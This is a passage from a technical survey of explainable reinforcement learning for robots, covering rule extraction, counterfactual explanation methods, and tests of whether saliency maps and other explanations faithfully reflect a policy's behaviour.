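Rules for deployment can also come from a teacher other than a control network. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026), a language model supervises a robot's path-tracking controller and helps it recover from failures, while a decision tree learns from the model's advice. The tree later worked without the language model and chose correctly in 18 to 19 of 20 new layouts. That matched a set of hand-written rules, and the robot reached its goal about a tenth sooner. Training also revised or removed rules whose consequences differed from what the language model had predicted, so the final tree differs from its teacher by design.

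Once the tree controls the robot, its rules are the policy itself rather than a post-hoc explanation of the network, so they can't misrepresent why the robot moves as it does. The rules can still be bad. A tree that learned to drive from the car that brakes at its own brake light would have the same fault. But if the light was one of the tree's named inputs, the developer could find the rule, see that it makes no sense and remove it.

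## What would have made the robot act differently?

A counterfactual explanation states directly what would have changed the robot's action, while a path through a decision tree shows this only indirectly, through its thresholds. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant who earned £30,000 and learns that the bank would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000. She can use this information without knowing how the bank's model works.

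If x is what a robot observes, π its policy and a′ the action somebody expected, the explanation is the solution x′ to

minimise dist(x, x′), subject to π(x′) = a′

x′ is the most similar situation in which the policy would have taken the expected action. Wachter and colleagues call it the closest possible world, and they leave open how to measure closeness.

A counterfactual describes how the policy behaves and may be misleading about the world. For the car that learned to brake when its own brake light was on, "with the light off, it would not have braked" is true, even though switching off the light doesn't make the road safer. Counterfactuals can therefore reveal that a policy relies on a shortcut, provided the search can change the light.

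### Two ways to speed up

Suppose the speed controller has the robot moving at 0.1 m/s, with an obstacle 1 metre away and a person present, and someone asks why it isn't going at least 0.4 m/s. Moving the obstacle wouldn't be enough, because the robot never exceeds 0.2 m/s when a person is present. Every answer to the question therefore involves removing the person, which raises the speed to 0.5 m/s.

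The Shapley values don't show what would have made the robot act differently. They attribute 0.3 m/s of the slowdown to the obstacle and 0.6 m/s to the person, but clearing the obstacle would raise the speed only to 0.2 m/s, not the 0.4 m/s a reader might expect.

The robot would have moved at 0.15 m/s if the obstacle had been 1.5 metres away, and faster than that if the person had been absent. Which change is smaller depends on how many metres count the same as one person. If one metre counts the same as one person, moving the obstacle half a metre is the smaller change. If the program measures distance in centimetres and nobody rescales the inputs, the obstacle distance has to change by 50 and the person input by only 1, so the program will return removing the person as the smaller change.

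Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals instead of only the closest, and considering which variables can change. Researchers disagree about whether the second point applies to robots. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs*, argue that it makes no sense to change a robot's state the way an applicant might increase her savings, and that an explanation only has to be physically possible. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, want explanations that people can act on, since someone who can't retrain a robot may still be able to rearrange its surroundings. Both views are reasonable for different inputs, since a warehouse worker can move a pallet out of the way but nobody can change the speed a ship already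 has.

### Changed states, actions and pasts

Three kinds of counterfactual answer different questions about a robot, and they need different information.

| What changes | Example for the speed controller | What it takes to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The state | With nobody present, the robot would have driven at 0.5 m/s. | The policy |
| The action | At a constant 0.5 m/s, it would have hit the obstacle after two seconds. | A model of the world |
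| The past | Had it started its approach four seconds later, it would now be 1.5 metres away and driving at 0.15 m/s. | Both |

The last example assumes that the robot started 2 metres from the obstacle with the person already there. It describes a history that could have happened, whereas the changed state does not specify how the person came to be absent.

A counterfactual can also change the agent's goal or its policy. According to Dong, Zhang and Feng, whose method appears below, Gajcin and Dusparic's *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers what an agent would have done with a different goal, among other things. In *BXRL* (2026), Rachum, Amitai and colleagues discuss COUNTERPOL, an earlier method that looks for the smallest change to the policy that would bring its average reward to a chosen level. They propose replacing the reward with a measure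 of any behaviour a developer cares about, but haven't implemented this. They warn that several equally small changes may exist. For example, the speed controller would drive at 0.2 m/s in the present situation if its formula had 0.6 instead of 0.8, or d instead of d/2.

### Finding the altered state

When a policy's input is a short list of facts, a program can search exhaustively for the smallest changes that would lead to a different action. Elashkin and Grumberg's method, STACHE, measures the distance between two states by adding up the differences in their numerical facts, plus 1 for every other fact that differs. It examines the states one step from the current one, then those two steps away, and so on, continuing only from states where the policy still chooses the same action. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The search can't miss them, because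 every earlier state on a shortest route to one has the original action.

STACHE also reports the robustness region, the connected set of states in which the action stays the same. In a taxi game, a trained agent on its passenger's square chose to pick the passenger up. The region had three states, which differed only in the destination, and moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action. When the same agent was driving south to fetch a passenger, the region had 125 states. Both sizes make sense because a pickup works in only one place, while driving south is right in many. An untrained agent that drove into a wall had a region of nine states, so the size alone doesn't show whether a decision is good.

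Exhaustive search isn't possible with continuous inputs, so Gjærum and colleagues search a linear model tree fitted to the network. Their algorithm visits the leaves in order of how many branching points separate them from the current leaf. The tree's formula is linear within each leaf, so a solver can quickly find the best altered state there. The algorithm then gives that state to the network and reports the network's action. The resulting statement is true of the network even if the tree is inaccurate, but an inaccurate tree can make the search miss the smallest change. On average, an explanation took 0.036 seconds for a policy that docks a simulated ship and 0.21 seconds for one that balances a pendulum.

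Counterfactuals are harder to produce for camera images, because the smallest change to the pixels that alters a network's action is often noise too faint for a person to see. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) therefore trained networks to redraw whole Atari screens. An encoder compresses the screen, and a generator redraws it from the compressed version and the agent's action probabilities. A third network is trained to predict those probabilities from the compressed version alone, while the encoder is trained to make those predictions fail. The generator then has to rely on the probabilities for anything on the screen that relates to the action, so changing them produces a screen for a different action.

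*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) treats the problem as translation. It sorts recorded screens by the action the agent took, then trains a network to convert a screen from one group into a similar screen from another.

### Better actions and different histories

Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, look for a sequence of actions that would have earned more reward than the recorded one while staying close to it. They measure the distance between the sequences as

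D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

where aₜ is the recorded action at step t, a′ₜ the alternative, and δ a small constant that prevents division by zero. They then train a new policy to maximise the total reward minus λD, where λ sets how much a deviation costs. Because the measure is relative, changing a speed from 0.1 to 0.2 m/s costs about ten times as much as changing it from 1.0 to 1.1.

In a simulated moon landing, this method found a better sequence for 81% of recorded segments. Running the original policy again did so for 61%, so many of the recordings were easy to improve on. When Dong and colleagues compared the best results of the two methods, the extra reward outweighed the extra deviation in only 38% of cases. That figure rose to 94% after training under three strengths of gravity, but each test set had only 12 segments. The method can show what a robot could have done better, but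 it doesn't explain why the policy produced a worse sequence.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, include RACCER-Rewind in a software library called EARL. This method goes back a few steps and searches for other actions that would have led to a state where the policy decides differently. The search favours short sequences, actions the policy would be likely to take, and results that don't depend on luck. A related method, RACCER-Advance, searches forwards from the present.

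### Reverse world models

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after a given action, and some agents learn one to practise in. Singh and colleagues added a second network, a reverse model, that predicts backwards. If a user expected action a instead of the one the agent took, the world model predicts the state s′ that would have followed a. The reverse model then generates an image of the state s that should have come before s′, and this image is the explanation.

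The reverse model learns from the agent's recorded experience in reverse order. By Bayes' rule, a perfect one would give each earlier state a probability proportional to

P(s′ | s, a) × π(a | s) × P(s)

where π(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in that state while the data were collected. The model therefore favours familiar states in which the agent tended to choose a. It doesn't look for the smallest change, and nothing in the formula guarantees that the final policy would choose a in the generated state. Running the policy on the generated image would be a simple check.

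Singh and colleagues tested the images on 70 people. The participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in four scenarios, set in a grid world with fictional recipes. In each scenario, somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to pick the cause of the failure from 16 combinations of object and event. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw what the agent had expected at each snapshot.

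| What had happened | Correct with generated images | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-essential object removed | 27% | 3% |
| Essential object moved | 86% | 33% |
| Essential object blocked | 62% | 27% |
| Essential object removed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The group with the images was also more satisfied, reported a lower mental workload, and took about as long as the other group. It trusted the agent more too, which isn't clearly an improvement, since the agent had failed in all four scenarios.

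The difference in accuracy is too large to be chance, but the design made the task easier for the group with images. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging layout, so the reverse model had only that layout to reproduce. Participants could find the cause by spotting the difference between two pictures. A snapshot of the training layout might have helped them just as much, but the study didn't test this. A robot that has worked in many kitchens has no single expected layout, so the reverse model's task would be much harder.

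### When is an action different enough?

A taxi that turns left instead of right has clearly acted differently, but when a robot's actions are continuous, almost any change in its situation alters them slightly. With the speed controller, moving the obstacle 1 millimetre further away raises the speed by a tenth of a millimetre per second, which technically counts as a counterfactual.

Asking for an exact action has the opposite problem. If a user asks why the speed controller isn't driving at exactly 0.4 m/s, the answer is that the person would have to leave and the obstacle would have to be 20 centimetres nearer. The second change only keeps the robot from going faster than 0.4 m/s. Asking about "at least 0.4 m/s" gives the sensible answer, that the person would have to leave, so a method for robots should accept ranges.

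Gjærum and colleagues avoid setting a target by rewarding large changes in the action. Without its term for simplicity, their formula minimises

|x − x′| − (y − y′)²

where y and y′ are the original and altered actions. For the speed controller, counting one metre the same as one person, changing nothing scores 0, removing the person scores 0.84, and removing both the person and the obstacle scores 1.19. Changing nothing has the lowest score and wins. If we multiply the squared term by 3, removing both wins. No multiplier makes removing only the person the best answer. Searching one leaf at a time helps, because every leaf except the current one requires some change.

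The paper's simplicity term seems to have the wrong sign. It subtracts the number of changed inputs from a quantity that the solver minimises, which would favour changing many inputs, although the stated aim is to change few.

The same question can arise when actions come from a list. In their test of EARL, Gajcin and colleagues explained a policy that moves bicycles between five simulated rental stations. Each action specifies two stations and a number of bicycles. The researchers accepted any change of action as a counterfactual, so sending five bicycles instead of four would have counted, though an operator would hardly call that a different decision.

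Rachum and colleagues suggest defining the behaviour as a number before trying to explain it. To explain why a driving policy overtakes instead of staying in its lane, a developer would measure how much more probable overtaking is in that situation. Jerky movement could be measured as the average squared difference between consecutive actions. Someone still has to decide how large a drop in jerkiness would matter.

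### Could the altered situation occur?

An altered state may be physically impossible. The pendulum policy receives the horizontal and vertical position of the pendulum's free end, which always lies on a circle. A search designed to favor simple explanations will tend to change only one coordinate, which nearly always moves the end off the circle. Gjærum and colleagues suggest replacing the two coordinates with the pendulum's angle, or adding the equation of the circle as a constraint. Either works for a pendulum, but no short equation separates possible camera images of a kitchen from impossible ones.

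Gajcin and colleagues compared two ways of generating states in their bicycle test. After about 16 hours of training, GANterfactual-RL, which they adapted to work without images, produced an explanation in under a millisecond. But only 82% of its states were possible. The others broke rules such as the limit on how many bicycles a station can hold. The RACCER methods necessarily scored 100%, because they search only states that the simulator can reach. They took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, which is too slow for a moving robot.

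None of the methods made small changes. GANterfactual-RL altered 69% of the 38 inputs on average. The best method, a version of RACCER that uses tree search, altered 31%, or about 12 inputs. A person learns little about which inputs mattered from an explanation that changes 12 of them.

Excluding every unusual situation can also be a mistake. The recordings from the corridor with the bright floor never show the floor bright when nobody is there, but that combination is physically possible. A search for counterfactuals should allow it when the aim is to find shortcuts, but might leave it out when the aim is to advise the robot's user.

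### When an edited image changes too much

Saulières shows how image generation can go wrong in the game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent was moving right, and Olson and colleagues' method generated a screen meant to show what would have made it move left. Ms. Pac-Man was missing from that screen, so it couldn't show why she would turn. She was at least partly visible on the screen generated by GANterfactual-RL.

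A generator can also make less obvious errors. It learns which things appear together, so in the corridor with the bright floor, it would probably darken the floor whenever it removed the person. The policy's speed might rise on the new image, but the developer couldn't tell which of the two changes caused it. To find out, the developer can undo the edits one at a time and run the policy after each, or rearrange the real scene, as in the tests of saliency maps on edited game states.

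### Is the model of the world right?

Running the policy on a changed state shows whether the robot would have acted differently. Whether another action would have led to a better outcome also depends on how the world would have responded, and a simulator may get that wrong. In the speed controller example, the predicted collision after two seconds depends on the obstacle staying still. If the obstacle is another robot that moves aside, there is no collision.

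Chance events are a further difficulty for counterfactuals. Marfil and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which separates predicting an action's effect from working out what would have happened on a particular occasion. The second requires keeping everything else about that occasion the same, including chance events. If a wheel slipped on a wet patch, the counterfactual run should include the same wet patch. Dong and colleagues' method instead has the simulator draw new random events, so in a random environment the better result may be due partly to better luck. They note that an earlier method by Tsirtsis and colleagues used an explicit causal model but worked only for actions chosen from a list.

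Another weakness of learned world models is that they are reliable only in situations like those they were trained on. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that such models tend to lose information about how parts of the world behave if the policy doesn't need it. A user who asks about an unusual action is therefore likely to get a less accurate answer.

### Which disturbance caused the failure?

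After a failed task, an operator may want to know what to fix. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, estimate how much the risk of failure would fall if one visual disturbance, such as fog or blur, were gone:

Δₖ = r(c; s) − r(c without k; s)

Here s is the scene and instruction, c the set of disturbances present, and r the probability that the robot fails.

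Measuring each disturbance's effect directly would mean repeating the task many times with and without it. Sobolewski and colleagues instead train a separate network on recorded episodes. The network represents the scene as one list of numbers and the disturbances as another, with a block for each type of disturbance. Training pushes a block towards zero when its disturbance is absent. To estimate the effect of removing fog, the method sets the fog block to zero and predicts the risk again.

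They tested OpenVLA and π0.5 on ten simulated tasks with six disturbances, alone and in 17 combinations. The table shows the average error of Δₖ against the differences in measured failure rates, in percentage points. The last column covers three general vision-language models, which were given one success and one failure for each disturbance.

| Policy | One disturbance | Several disturbances | Vision-language models |
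| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 10 | 10 | 21 to 31 |
| π0.5 | 2 | 6 | 25 to 41 |

Removing disturbances one at a time can mislead. When OpenVLA faced both changed lighting and a shifted camera, the method estimated that correcting the lighting alone would lower the risk of failure by 4 percentage points, correcting the camera alone by 19, and correcting both by 86, close to the measured 85. Either disturbance was enough to cause failure, so an operator who fixed only one would see little improvement and might wrongly conclude that the one they fixed was harmless.

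The error figures are weaker evidence than they seem because Sobolewski and colleagues compared the estimates with average failure rates for each combination of disturbances, not with what would have happened in the individual episode. Their network recognised which disturbances were present with over 99% accuracy, so a developer could get similar estimates by looking up the average failure rates in a table. The vision-language models did not have these averages. The network's predictions of which disturbed OpenVLA episodes would fail are better evidence that it adds something. It rated a failed episode as more likely to fail than a successful one 92 to 93% of the time, compared with 86% for a table of averages. Its estimate for fog also changed with the fog's thickness.

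On a physical arm that had to put a cube in a bowl, the estimates for a version of π0.5 were again close to the measured values.

| Disturbance | Measured fall in failure rate | Estimate | Vision-language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-darkness | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Blur | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Extra object | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.35 |

With 25 episodes per condition, a measured rate near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.1 either way, so the exact match for fog is partly luck. The measured values also include the episodes used for training. The ranking is more convincing, particularly for the extra object, whose effect the vision-language model greatly overestimated. In one demonstration, the method gave the darkness a high score while the task was running, and the robot succeeded after the lighting was corrected.

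The method handles only disturbances that were labeled in its training data. It also predicts risk from a separate image encoder, so it can recommend that an operator turn on the lights but can't identify which part of the scene the policy misread.

### Beyond gridworlds and Atari

Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning have been used outside simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Gjærum and colleagues explained a ship-docking policy with several continuous outputs, and Dong and colleagues explained insulin doses in a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, as well as the moon landings. Gajcin and colleagues, writing four years after the ship-docking study, claim that such explanations have so far appeared only in simplified environments, which is wrong as a general statement. In their abstract, they say more carefully that existing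 implementations are "usually" limited to toy examples and benchmarks.

None of the studies described here explained why a physical robot chose a particular movement. The ship, the pendulum, the patients and the lander were all simulated, as were Gajcin and colleagues' bicycles. Sobolewski and colleagues used a physical arm, but they explained its risk of failure.

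## How is the faithfulness of an explanation tested on a moving robot?

To test whether an explanation is faithful, researchers change something it marks as important and check whether the policy's behavior changes. They can do this on one recorded observation and compare the next action, or let the robot continue and see whether it still completes the task. The two tests can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Some common scores don't involve the policy's response, so they can't measure faithfulness.

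### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes inputs in the order the explanation ranks them, starting with the most important. For an image classifier, researchers plot its confidence against the number of pixels removed. If the ranking is faithful, confidence falls quickly. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so confidence should rise quickly. The score for each test is the area under its curve.

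A policy with continuous outputs often has no confidence to plot, but the test can use the change in its action instead:

deletion score = (1/n) Σₖ ‖π(x) − π(x₋ₖ)‖

Here n is the number of inputs, and x₋ₖ is the observation with the k top-ranked inputs set to their reference values. A higher score is better. The table shows this calculation for the speed controller at d = 1 and p = 1, with the wall colour as a third input that the controller ignores.

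| Ranking | Change after one removal (m/s) | After two | After three | Deletion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, distance, wall | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Distance, person, wall | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Wall, distance, person | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

The insertion test gives the same result. The test starts from the open corridor. Restoring the person brings the robot's speed to within 0.1 m/s of the correct value, while restoring the distance leaves the speed 0.4 m/s too high.

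Both tests depend only on the ranking. The Shapley values and the one-at-a-time resets differed on how much the obstacle mattered, but both ranked the person first, so they would get the same scores here.

The deletion and insertion tests can disagree when inputs are redundant. Suppose a robot's front and wrist cameras both show a cup, and either view is enough to find it. The robot moves the same way when one view is deleted, but inserting that view alone also restores the whole movement. Cheng and colleagues describe a third variant, which removes the inputs marked as unimportant and checks that performance hardly changes.

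### The replacement can decide the result

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) used insertion to compare five perturbation methods, including the Greydanus method, SARFA and RISE. For 1,000 states from each of four games, they covered the screen, then uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. They left out deletion because it resembles how these methods produce their maps.

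Huber and colleagues either blacked out the screen or covered it with random noise. They tracked the value the agent gave its chosen move, which partly reflects how good the whole situation is. They also tracked the move's advantage, which measures only how good the move is within that situation. The table shows some of the Pac-Man results for the value, where higher is better.

| Saliency map | Screen covered in black | Screen covered in noise |
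| --- | --- | --- |
| Made by covering patches in black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Made by covering patches in grey | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Random | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The same method could be far better than a random map or worse than one, depending on the colours used to make and test the map. SARFA generally did best on the advantage, while covering patches did best on the value. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps beat every method in the main comparison when the researchers measured the advantage on a noisy screen. The margins were tiny compared with the variation between states, so the test couldn't distinguish those methods from random maps.

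Rescaling the curves can also distort them. *Saliency-R1* (2026) and *GLIMPSE* (2025), which test explanations of vision-language models, set the output for a blank or blurred image to 0 and the output for the original to 1. When Huber and colleagues tried this on the Pac-Man agent's values, the standard deviation between states was 10 to 49, compared with 1 to 2 when they only divided by the original output. The agent sometimes gave a fully covered screen a higher value than the real one, so rescaling turned the curve upside down. A robot policy may also respond strongly to a blank camera image, so researchers should check that response before rescaling.

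Benchmarks for numerical inputs have the same difficulty. *XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) includes seven explanation methods, five metrics and six games, ranging from pole balancing with 4 inputs to a commercial basketball game with 520. Two metrics check whether the agent makes the same choice when the important or the unimportant inputs are masked. Two more measure how much its output changes when those inputs are disturbed, and the fifth measures stability.

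The benchmark can mask an input by setting it to zero, but zero is often a meaningful reading. In pole balancing, for example, an angle of zero means the pole is upright. All six games also have a fixed list of actions, so a version for robot arms would need a tolerance for deciding whether two movements count as the same.

Xiong and colleagues also propose their own method, TabularSHAP, which they describe as competitive with the others. It trains an ensemble of decision trees to imitate the agent and computes Shapley values for the trees. The trees may rely on different inputs from the agent, so it is useful that the benchmark's tests can run the original agent.

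### Removing and retraining

Deleting part of an image may change the robot's action a lot only because the edited image is unlike those the policy was trained on. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain) to deal with this problem. It can be adapted to a robot policy as follows.

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top t% of pixels in each image with an average colour.
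3. Train a new policy from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure how much worse it performs: ROAR(t) = J(π) − J(πₜ), where J is performance, π the original policy and πₜ the new one.

The new policy was trained on altered images throughout, so they are now familiar to it. In tests on image classifiers, Hooker and colleagues found that several popular methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, were no better than random selection at identifying important pixels.

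However, the maps explain the original policy, and retraining produces a new one. In the corridor where the floor is bright exactly when a person is present, a controller retrained without the person input would use brightness and perform just as well. ROAR would then score the person as unimportant, although the original controller relied on that input. The result is worse for the brake-light car. A faithful map highlights the light, but the car drives better when retrained without it, so the map gets a negative score.

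The shape of the removed region can also reveal information. If the map always marks the cup, the altered images have a patch of average colour wherever the cup was, and the new policy can learn to reach for the patch.

### Stability under noise

A stability test adds slight noise to the observation and compares the explanations before and after. A typical score is

instability = (‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖E(x)‖) / (‖x − x′‖ / ‖x‖)

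where E is the explanation and x′ the noisy observation. This measures neither faithfulness nor plausibility. As well as rewarding a fixed picture, it penalises faithful explanations that rightly change abruptly. With nobody present, the speed controller's gradient is 0.5 when the obstacle is 1.99 metres away and 0 when it is 2.01 metres away, and both values are correct.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) measured both faithfulness and stability on networks that inspect industrial products. A small transformer explained by attention rollout had less than half the deletion area of either family of convolutional networks, and a smaller area is better for a classifier. But its median stability was slightly lower, at about 0.93. The paper concludes that stability does not imply faithfulness. The deletion scores come from different networks, however,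 so the transformer's smaller area may only mean that it loses confidence more easily when pixels are missing.

Another problem with the noise test that Zhang and colleagues used for ISS is that they favoured methods with a small change in the policy's action, which they plotted against the stability of each map. That change was 0.002 for ISS and for attention maps, but 0.011 for maps of the network's internal values. Drawing a map doesn't alter the action, so the three figures should be equal if the noise was the same. The smaller change therefore isn't evidence for ISS.

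### Overlap with the right object

Mask overlap measures how much of a saliency map falls on the objects that a person or a simulator has marked as relevant. It measures plausibility, although researchers often present it as evidence that the map shows what the policy uses. The calculation uses only the map and the object outlines, so any policy with the same map would get the same score.

When an arm reaches for a decoy, for instance, a faithful map scores near zero, while a map that outlines the true target scores well but does not show why the arm failed. The chess study behind SARFA has the same limitation where it compares the highlighted pieces with those experts chose. Huber and colleagues point out that this comparison measures agreement with human reasoning, not with the agent's.

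*GLIMPSE* makes the same distinction for human attention. It warns that scoring an explanation by how well it matches where people look can penalise it for finding a different but valid cue, or for correctly showing the source of a model's mistake. Its deletion and insertion tests measure the model's response. When only the 5% of patches that attention rollout ranked highest were restored to a blurred image, the insertion score was −0.089, which means the model gave its answer a lower probability than when the whole image was blurred.

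Overlap between an explanation and outlined objects can support a claim of faithfulness if the outlines mark what the policy is known to use. A developer could move or cover each object, measure how the policy responds, and outline the objects that affect it.

Some robot studies measure record-keeping rather than faithfulness. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) simulates a warehouse robot that logs its sensor evidence, alternatives and reasons for every decision. One metric counts a decision as reconstructable if the log contains an action, the alternatives and a rationale, so a false rationale counts as much as a true one. The paper reports a score of 98.1%, but its count of 23 incomplete records out of 500 would give 95.4%. Its comparison figures for SHAP, LIME and attention are estimates based on what those methods can record, not results from running them. Such logs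 would help an accident investigator, but the metrics don't test whether the recorded reasons produced the robot's decisions.

### Planting a cue

A planted-cue test creates a shortcut on purpose, so that researchers can check explanations against a cue whose influence they have measured:

1. Record demonstrations in which some irrelevant cue usually accompanies one of the actions.
2. Train one policy on them and a control policy on demonstrations without this link.
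3. Switch the cue on and off in otherwise identical scenes, and measure the average change in each policy's action, ‖π(o with cue) − π(o without cue)‖.
4. Explain both policies. A faithful method should give the cue a high score only where the measured effect is large.

The third step matters because a policy may not learn to use the planted cue. The control policy helps identify explanation methods that highlight anything conspicuous.

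Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, reports a task of this kind on a physical arm, first published in *CUPID* (2025). The arm has to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally if nothing is on top of it and vertically if another book is. The demonstrations showed both motions equally often, but the horizontal pulls appeared more often against a white background. Agia tested the policy only against white. It succeeded in 44% of 25 trials, and often pulled the lower book out horizontally, causing the one on top to fall.

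Agia tried several methods for deciding which demonstrations to remove. One used a classifier to separate the robot's states in failed runs from those in successful runs, and it seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The error is understandable because the background was white in every test run, so it couldn't distinguish failures from successes. Another method, CUPID, estimates how much each demonstration contributed to success or failure. It singled out horizontal pulls against a white background, and a policy retrained on the filtered data succeeded in 84% of trials.

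The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the background was the cause. Removing horizontal pulls also makes vertical ones a larger share of the training data, which might have helped regardless of the background. Running the original policy against a different background would settle this.

CUPID traces failures to training examples, so the result doesn't show how well a saliency map would do. A map made by blurring parts of the image could easily miss this cue, since a blurred white wall is still white. Recolouring the wall to match the other background might change the policy's actions.

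### Which cue misleads the policy, and when?

The important cue can change during a task. Chavan and colleagues tested the imitation policy ACT by varying the look-alikes separately and recording where each attempt went wrong. The object and its container started in random positions, and each result came from 600 simulated runs.

| Look-alikes in the scene | Picked the right object | Placed it correctly after picking and lifting it |
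| --- | --- | --- |
| Three objects of the target's colour | 39.2% | 95.5% |
| Two containers of the target container's shape | 97.5% | 33.9% |

Colour caused errors in the policy's choice of object, and shape caused errors in its choice of container. A test using only frames from the reach would miss the errors caused by shape, and a saliency map averaged over the whole run could fail to distinguish the two effects. Chavan and colleagues caution that the pattern may be specific to the objects they used, because they didn't fully counterbalance colours and shapes.

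They also built a modified policy that receives a small picture of the object to pick up. In a separate test with cups, replacing this picture with one of a decoy raised the rate of picking the decoy from 0–1% to between 35% and 91%. The picture doesn't show where the object is in the scene, so the object's appearance alone redirected the arm. This is direct evidence that the policy used the picture, whereas the researchers treat their attention maps only as diagnostic. The swap could also test an explanation, because a faithful map should move to the decoy when the arm does.

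Their results give another reason to be wary of stability scores. The internal values of a policy trained with artificial distractors differed by only 0.0011 with and without look-alikes, compared with 0.1993 for the ordinary policy. The modified policy was less stable than the distractor-trained one, with a difference of 0.0125, yet it placed 100% of lifted objects correctly, compared with 66.3%. The modified policy had kept more information about where the container was.

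Chavan and colleagues found a similar split in their small test of π0.5, which they fine-tuned to handle medical instruments. The model chose the right destination in 10 of 10 trials with its usual visual cue and in 5 of 10 without it. Removing the cue did not affect the other steps.

### From one frame to a whole run

A single-frame test leaves out the closed loop, whereas a rollout test removes the input while the robot is moving and measures the outcome.

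For example, a robot might drive down a corridor for ten seconds with 0.4 metres of clearance on each side. Its policy uses two readings to set the robot's sideways speed ten times a second. In response to a drift reading, the policy steers left at 0.05 m/s to cancel a worn wheel's pull to the right. In response to a vibration reading, it adds 0.5 m/s, alternating between left and right with each command.

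| Missing reading | Change in each command | Sideways displacement over the run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift | 0.05 m/s | Grows to 0.4 m, then the robot hits the wall |
| Vibration | 0.5 m/s | Never more than 0.05 m |

A single-frame test ranks vibration far above drift, and squaring the change makes the ratio 100 to 1. But the robot hits the wall after eight seconds if it loses the drift reading, whereas it finishes the run almost exactly where it should if it loses the vibration reading.

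*IMPACT-VLA* compares the two approaches on 30 simulated manipulation tasks with the newer version of OpenVLA. It splits a successful run into three to six phases, at points where the arm's movement changes. The method can remove any of the four inputs (two cameras, joint readings and the instruction) in any phase. It treats each input in each phase as a block and ranks the blocks by their Shapley values for task success. In the deletion test, the robot repeats the task without the top one to five blocks, and the score reflects how much success is lost. In the insertion test, the robot has only those blocks, and the score reflects how much success returns. A higher score is better in both tests.

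| Ranking method | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley values from rollouts | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Removing one block at a time in rollouts | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random | 0.278 | 0.005 |

The rollout ranking was clearly better than the ranking based on immediate actions. On deletion, though, the immediate-action ranking achieved about three quarters of the rollout ranking's advantage over chance, so single-frame tests are a reasonable first filter. Removing one block at a time did almost as well as Shapley values on deletion but not on insertion, probably because it doesn't detect inputs that can substitute for each other. The comparison is biased towards the Shapley ranking because the test uses the same replacement values and measure of success as that ranking.

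Rollouts also show one block compensating for the loss of another. Among pairs of blocks that seemed redundant, the later block's contribution to success rose from 0.025 to 0.082 when the earlier one was missing. Some of this increase comes from how the pairs were selected, because *IMPACT-VLA* defines a pair as redundant if one block contributes more without the other. But the strongest pairs were also redundant in new runs, though less consistently than complementary pairs were complementary. In 62.5% of the redundant cases in which early damage had moved the arm off course, the later input helped the task succeed without bringing the arm back to its original path, so comparing paths is a poor substitute for checking whether the task succeeded.

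The outcome of a rollout can also change for reasons unrelated to the explanation. An image partly covered in grey is unfamiliar and may send the arm into a position it can't recover from, even if the covered region was irrelevant. Random blocks scored 0.278 on deletion, and the loss of success from removing top-ranked blocks is hard to interpret without that baseline. Editing images while the robot runs may also slow its control loop, which alone can cause failures, as it did with OpenVLA's 8-bit version.

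A robot's success also varies by chance from run to run. If a policy succeeds about half the time, reliably detecting a drop of 10 percentage points takes roughly 400 runs with the input and 400 without it. Starting each pair of runs from the same scene with the same random noise can reduce this number, but a physical scene never repeats exactly.

### Why one score can't rank all four families

The four families produce different kinds of output, so each needs its own test.

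| Family | What it produces | Suitable test | What a perfect score can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution | A score for each input | Deletion and insertion | Wrong sizes or signs |
| Attention visualisation | A weight for each token | Deletion and insertion, or attention knockout | Information that other tokens carry |
| Rule extraction | Rules that predict actions | Fidelity, and rollouts of the surrogate | Different reasons for the same actions |
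| Counterfactual explanation | A changed situation and its result | Making the change and running the policy | A much smaller change with the same effect |

A fidelity of 98% can't sensibly be converted into a deletion score. A decision tree could be turned into a ranking of inputs for a deletion test, but this would discard its thresholds, which are the main reason to extract rules. A counterfactual doesn't rank the inputs, so it gets no deletion score even if it is entirely correct about the policy.

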